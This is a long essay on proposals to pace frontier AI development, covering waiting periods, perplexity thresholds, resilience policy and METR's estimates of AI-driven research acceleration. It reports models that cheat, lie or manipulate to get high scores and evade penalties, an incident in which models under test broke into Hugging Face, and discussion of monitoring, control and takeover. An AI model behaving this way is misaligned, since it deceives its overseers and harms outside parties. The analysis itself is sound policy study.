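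The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more pessimistic than either company. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but doesn't speak for it. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which he and Wiblin published as a transcript, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would make the decisions people now make about what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

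Christiano argues that by rewarding models for high scores, developers produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the models didn't come to treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

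Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to be that careless, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion, since there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on.

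The estimate doesn't show how much a slowdown alone would help, because its condition combines speed with ease. A developer who took twice as long but trained models in the same way might get the same models later. Christiano would probably slow development now, so that people have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow it when that matters most.

### Checks inside the companies

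Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, instead of waiting until they release it, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. An unreleased model can still go wrong or be stolen. Companies would also disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Mowshowitz supports these reports and wants independent audits of them, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

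Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would then test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, threats to national security and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh writes that this, together with the thresholds described below, comes close to a licence to train. It is also much stronger than what Anthropic has lobbied for. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI noted that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, an October draft, would let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm.

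*Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices. They would look at training processes as well as finished models. Without them, outsiders would have to take the company's word for most of the other measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access, but neither yet gives it in full.

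In September, Amodei considered two ways to pace frontier development. Regulators could limit the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or they could set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Under a fixed limit, a company that works harder on safety may go no faster than one that doesn't. The limit also loses its effect as developers learn to train better models with the same computing power.

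### The waiting period

Amodei's newest proposal would slow recursive self-improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to help build later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it is used to build the next.

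Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this delay, which exempts safety and security work. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

To illustrate the effect of the wait's length, suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research, so that four successive generations take 180, 90, 45 and 22 days to build.

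| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | 90-day wait, with other work at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 194 | 270 | 225 |
| 2 | 90 | 104 | 180 | 135 |
| 3 | 45 | 59 | 135 | 90 |
| 4 | 22 | 36 | 112 | 44 |
| Total days | 337 | 393 | 697 | 494 |

A 14-day wait adds 8% to the time the first generation takes, but 64% to the fourth. The control rod is a good comparison because the wait has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect once progress is fast. Without a wait, if the halving went on forever, all the generations after the fourth would together take only about 23 more days. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 90-day wait would limit progress to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26, however good the models became.

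People and older models would keep working during the wait, though, so the real delay would be smaller. The last column assumes that they make progress half as fast as they would with the new model's help. In 90 days they then make the progress that would take 45 days with its help, so the wait delays each of the first three generations by 45 days instead of 90. They can build the fourth in 44 days without using the newest model, so it appears while people are still studying its predecessor. At that point the waiting period no longer serves Amodei's purpose, and the capability thresholds would have to stop the company instead.

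Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Even a longer wait might not lead to a better understanding of the model. When the 90 days are over, the model can be used whether or not anyone has learned what it might do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. According to Common Dreams' summary of their essay, judging models one by one could therefore give dangerous development a stamp of approval.

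One reply is that Amodei proposes more than a wait. According to Freedom Bunker, testers and embedded evaluators could use the wait to examine the model, and a qualified agency could extend it. But to know when to extend it, the agency would need the ability that Westover and Sheffield say nobody has.

I think a better reply is that a fixed wait is useful because it doesn't require that ability. Test-based approval depends on how good the test is, but a wait limits how quickly a flaw can pass from one generation to the next even if every test misses it.

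It also leaves more time for people outside the company to notice trouble.

Anthropic's recent delay shows that a company can use extra time to improve security. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security and monitoring. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them identified by Anthropic's own models, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It is less clear whether extra time would also improve alignment, since engineers know much better what a security flaw looks like than what a misaligned model looks like. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day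 rule.

### A limit relative to people

OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds, with no waiting period. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

To measure perplexity, a developer gives a model text that it hasn't seen in training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

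$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores, which competitors can use to judge how advanced the company's models are. On a fixed sample of company code, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, so a modest improvement in prediction accompanied a very large gain in ability.

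Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and their scores are then too close to compare. But perplexity doesn't show what a model can do. He expects new abilities to appear as perplexity falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, for instance when developers train it to reason, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out. And companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and another's average five. If their models score 0.8 and 1.0 per token, the first looks better, but both score 0.2 per character. Companies can correct for this by comparing scores per character. Differences in training data are harder to correct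 for, because a model trained on more code tends to predict code better without being better at everything else.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. An example would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI likewise wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the models, since more capable models have been harder to monitor.

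Neither document gives a number for how far AI may exceed people, or for the score at which developers should first stop, so there is no definite limit for a developer to break. Perplexity would be hard to use for setting these numbers, because it compares models with each other and not with people. A model could predict text far better than any person and still be worse than people at running a company.

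According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman replied that this is a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and that society has to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. For now, he expects monitoring and alignment to be the constraint on progress. Developers could therefore agree on a first limit without settling the larger question. There is also a case for not setting numerical limits too early, since it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores.

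These are good reasons not to set a final number in 2026, but they don't rule out a provisional one. Pachocki already expects unknown abilities to appear at around 0.70, so OpenAI could have proposed that developers stop short of that score until they have better monitors.

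## The view that existing institutions can keep up without a slowdown

People reject both a ban and a mandated slowdown for different reasons. Some expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Others fear that a slowdown would let a rival take the lead, or expect AI to strengthen defences as quickly as it strengthens attacks. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, and one of the best-known defenders of gradual change rejects the race for the lead.

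### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring gradual change. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic measures, and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

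"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them, and both from diffusion, in which people and organizations change how they work. Invention can be very fast without speeding up product development or diffusion. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity. Factories gained little from it until their owners rearranged them around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

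The need for reliability slows product development too. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely test unproven cars on a large scale. In other industries, employees haven't written down much of what an AI system would need to know, and privacy rules limit what companies may share.

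In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the evidence still fits this account. His team tested models that three frontier companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks give the same 70% score to an agent that always succeeds at the same seven tasks out of ten and to one that fails at any task 30% of the time. A company could safely give the first agent those seven tasks, but the second has only a $0.7^7 \approx 8\%$ chance of getting seven in a row right.

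He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, a 30-day project would still take 20 days.

Some evidence from outside Princeton also suggests that AI diffuses slowly. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% reported that AI contributed to their operating profits. Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning* reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark, who has no obvious reason to play down his company's product, expects diffusion to be slower and messier than the industry assumes.

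### Control without mastering a superior mind

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but they deny that people must outwit it to control it. They argue that control depends on how much power AI has, meaning its ability to change its environment. They would rather prevent capable systems from gaining power than rely on making powerful systems well-meaning.

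They borrow most of their methods from older branches of engineering. Security engineers give each program only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. The research-group leader from earlier could restrict her agent to writing to people on a fixed list and delay every message by ten minutes. The agent then couldn't reach a journalist, however clever it was, and she wouldn't have to approve each message.

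Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual comparison between people and AI is wrong, because people will have AI too. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions matter a great deal for their argument, because if an AI system could talk the group leader into extending the list, the list would no longer protect her.

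Competition might still push companies to remove such limits, as Aguirre expects. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can address the cases where this incentive is too weak. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because social harms are much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than crashes are to a car. Gradual loss of control inside a company would probably be hard to trace as well.

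Narayanan claims that people can keep control of AI, but he doesn't promise that they will, since that depends on politics. He says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take hard work.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, build early-warning systems and help the operators of vulnerable infrastructure defend it. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which limits who can have powerful AI, because it depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on that barrier has few other defenses.

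In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan followed up with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers could justify blocking the sale of some models. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly even though it could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rival states to match the best models within months. They also recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

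Resilience carries a risk if they are wrong about superintelligence. They cautiously favour releasing *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments should therefore be ready to change course, but that is difficult here because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

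Kapoor and Narayanan are also unimpressed by what governments have done so far. Resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at providing either. They warn that if it doesn't improve, it will have to resort to more drastic measures. It took such a measure three weeks later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). So a government can act on AI within hours, but this one used the kind of unilateral order that Kapoor and Narayanan hope to make unnecessary.

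### What slow diffusion leaves out

The decades that hospitals and banks may take to adopt AI don't give anyone the same amount of time to notice what is happening inside an AI company, which invents the model, builds the tools around it and is the first to use it. The need for reliability also slows AI research much less than it slows self-driving cars, because a failed experiment wastes computing time, while a failed self-driving car can kill someone.

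The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that AI would expand each frontier company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. In November, Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasted companies that use AI to improve their unreleased models with a bank whose chatbot couldn't sort out a funds transfer. Both are consistent with AI spreading slowly through the economy, but together they mean outsiders increasingly judge AI by products well behind those its developers use.

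In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project makes the objection more strongly. It expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant.

Narayanan said in July that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. But he doubts that every other advance would follow from it. A system that improves itself might still lack human creativity, and slow tests such as clinical trials would still slow it down. These constraints limit how suddenly the economy could change, but they don't protect anyone from a system that can break into computers.

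He and Kapoor have also tested whether AI can do the research that self-improvement would require. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. This is direct evidence against full automation in the summer of 2026, though two papers are a small sample and models have improved since.

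Narayanan attributes such results to AI being much better at tasks whose answers are easy to verify. The mathematics AI produced in the autumn fits this explanation, but fits less well with his remark in July that AI seemed nowhere close to humanity's great creative leaps, except possibly in narrow areas. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

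Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of invention matters less. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing its models when they harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have stopped the models whatever they were trying to do, and that the same defences work against human criminals. This may well be right, but their case then depends on how quickly organizations can improve their defences.

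### The fear of losing the lead

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump objected that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that he also said the only AI regulation America needs is a "strong and smart president". Hours later, he phoned into a live podcast recording and said robots would not take over.

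Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took that call on stage and praised Trump's earlier comments. Hindustan Times reports that Huang often urged the president to regulate lightly. Together with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, he had recently helped stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator.

The most detailed argument for this view comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March and then co-chaired a White House advisory council. In August he compared testing models before release to queuing at the "DMV", the office that issues driving licences in the US. He said models would wait for approval while China pulled ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

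But he doesn't oppose every slowdown. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they didn't need a regulator's permission or an antitrust exemption. If they refused to act without new rules, he argued, that would suggest they really wanted *regulatory capture*, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

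The charge is plausible in general, because large companies can afford lawyers and paperwork that small ones can't. It fits Amodei's proposal less well, since his rules would exempt companies far from the frontier, though they would still burden a newcomer that caught up. White House officials privately looked into whether Sacks's own investments could gain from blocking regulation, but whether the rules would work is a separate question from either side's motives.

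Sacks's answer is also hard to reconcile with the argument from rivalry, because if a slowdown would give China the lead, a voluntary one would too. And if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to build something, as he suggests, they might violate the antitrust law that he doesn't want suspended.

He expects product liability and customer demand to keep companies careful. A company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack may have to pay for it, and he argues that customers will want predictable models anyway after the Hugging Face break-in. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026.

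Liability gives companies a good incentive to prevent ordinary accidents, but it's too weak for the largest ones because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would therefore benefit society but lose money for shareholders.

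The argument from rivalry is stronger when the rival is more careless. Suppose a country that rushes has a 20% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while one that takes its time has a 10% chance but builds it first only half the time. If its rival also has a 20% chance of losing control, slowing down cuts the overall risk from 20% to 15%. If the rival's chance is 30%, the overall risk stays at 20%, and the slower country has given up its lead without making anyone safer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slowdown by one country alone can fail to reduce the risk. Even then, a 20% risk may not be acceptable, and rushing may not keep anyone in control.

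Trump and Sacks would dispute the 20%. In 2025, Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. By September 2026, he was telling the companies that he didn't see what they saw in their laboratories, and that they should slow down if it scared them. This is an odd position for him to take, because it leaves the judgment to companies whose motives he distrusts.

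China's reaction gives Sacks some support. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Sacks cites the short American lead as a reason not to regulate, but Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project sees it as a reason to seek a treaty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he agrees that the lead is too short for the slowdown he thinks safety requires. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

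Narayanan rejects the premise of a race between countries to develop AI. He thinks no single capability will unlock AI's economic benefits, and that a country therefore gains more from using AI well than from inventing it first.

### Whether defence speeds up too

If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, slowing it down may not make anyone safer. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. Training AI models to refuse to look for flaws would deprive defenders of that help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

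Attackers had a clear advantage for a while during the transition. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could take down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI might upset the balance again. They also concede that attackers don't face the slow process organizations go through to adopt new technology.

This concession matters because defenders usually do have to go through slow diffusion. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a software update, and attackers need 40 days to work out from the update which flaw it fixes. The hospital is then protected with 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital still takes 30, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even if AI also helped the software company write the fix overnight. The slow diffusion that protects patients from untested AI also delays the hospital's defences.

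Kapoor and Narayanan propose helping the slowest defenders directly. They want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who find flaws in systems outside the technology industry. Governments can already screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not AI helped plan it.

They would also accept some delay, and write that defenders could gain time to prepare if companies voluntarily had their models tested before release. This brings them closer to Amodei than their opposition to "extraordinary" measures suggests, though they prefer voluntary commitments to licences and expect any restriction to give defenders only a few months. That would be plenty for the hospital in the example, provided someone pays for it to install updates faster.

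## How fast AI is improving, and how much of the speed comes from AI itself

The value of a few months' delay depends on how far AI advances in that time. Much of the best evidence comes from the nonprofit METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, then published its conclusions without most of the supporting evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.

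### Twice the earlier rate

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case relies on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which adds benchmarks that aren't public. The index uses item response theory, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3*. This is a method from educational testing, and in its usual form a model's expected score on a benchmark is

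$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all these numbers together puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This doesn't mean the models became twice as capable, because the ratio compares points gained per year. It is a fair comparison of progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom.

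The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis. Under other analytic choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, though most variants are near 2. The estimate is 1.4 when METR counts all developers' models. The difference may arise because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, the speed-up would be less alarming, because a company that is behind can follow methods others have shown to work, and it loses that advantage once it leads.

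An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a capability threshold at two years of progress in one year. The estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show which side of the threshold the company was on. According to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anthropic has since said that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

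### Ord's one-off jump

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. In Rodriguez's summary of his argument, Anthropic's Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Excluding that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

By Anthropic's own figures, its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came out later but is a smaller model, and it scored only about 1 point above the trend. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings about 26 points. Without the 5.8 points, it would bring about 20, or 1.5 times the earlier rate. This is a rough check, not Ord's own calculation, but it shows how much one unusual model can affect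 the estimate.

After a jump, AI is further ahead than people expected, but progress then returns to its earlier pace unless developers can repeat the jump with a still larger model. If the trend itself is faster, people have less and less time to prepare for each new model.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence, so it gives them no reason to reject Ord's reading of the scores.

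The unreleased models provide a better reply. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether the comparison with other companies undermined METR's result. He expected to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced. Ord's figure of 1.4 times the earlier rate is still an acceleration, but it means about 17 months of progress in a year rather than 24.

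### Tasks that are easy to grade

All these estimates concern tasks that a program or language model can grade, such as a coding problem with a known answer. METR warns that it may be overestimating the acceleration, because messier work may not have sped up as much.

There is some evidence that AI is improving more slowly than forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted.

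But the index can also understate progress. Rodriguez points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests aren't rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. When models already do well on a test, their scores have little room to rise.

Revenue avoids the grading problem, since customers pay for what is useful to them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this speedup comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

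METR's assessment also covers only one company, Anthropic. OpenAI and Google use AI in nearly all their technical work too, but that doesn't show how much AI speeds up their progress. If Anthropic is unusual, the figure for the whole industry could be closer to 1.4 than to 2.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

*AI R&D acceleration* is how much faster AI improves because AI helps with the research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

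METR first ruled out training compute, the computing power used to train models. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it did so before October 2025 too. Steady growth in compute would give steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures and is confident that this was not the cause. Other ordinary explanations are a wave of hiring, a large amount of new data, or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

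AI explains the timing better. The scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR that AI had sped up their work, and one credited promising discoveries to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

Human researchers may have started the acceleration. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview and concluded that human research had produced them without significant help from the AI models of the time. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is for October 2026, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's account. Progress can also accelerate without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three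 of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output by mid-year, though some of his colleagues disagree.

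The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a simple model of why individual gains shrink on the way to the company's total. Research needs labour to come up with ideas and write the code, and it needs computing power to test them. In his model,

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the compute available for research. If $K$ stays the same, then making labour 12 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of $12^{0.55}$, or about 3.9. Merely doubling the rate takes 3.5 times as much labour.

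However, companies can buy more research compute, and Tadepalli thinks this undermines METR's 80% figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand their compute in proportion to test the extra ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress, with labour responsible for only 55% of the growth. Some of that labour may come from new hires. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, and says his conclusion doesn't depend on Greenblatt's equation.

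He doesn't contradict METR about training compute, because the compute for experiments is a different quantity. The two estimates may also partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, the resulting progress wouldn't have happened without AI, and one could reasonably credit it to AI. But a regulator who wants to slow progress needs to know what to restrict more than what to credit. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours limits on research compute, which Amodei considered in September before choosing capability thresholds instead.

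Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### What AI does in the research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. The share was 1% in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

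Automating a quarter of the work is not enough to double the speed. Suppose a project takes 100 working days and AI takes over 26 of them completely, requiring no human time. People still have to do the other 74 days' work, so the project goes $100/74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. To double the speed, AI must also speed up the work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI accelerates research mainly by assisting people, although autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role.

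People still contribute largely judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still far behind them in choosing goals. Claude's ability to choose which experiments to run falls in between. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

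Better choices would also let a company get more out of the same compute. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose experiments became twice as efficient would progress $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$ times as fast with the same labour and chips.

But models may be good at picking the next experiment and still bad at sustaining a line of research for a week. The agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's experiment made little progress in six days. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

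### When the feedback speeds up

Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

Economists describe this with a simple model. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, roughly how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let $R$ be research effort. Software then grows at the rate

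$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda},$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ represents how much harder improvements become as people use up the easy ones. The exponent $\lambda$ represents how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't do everything in parallel.

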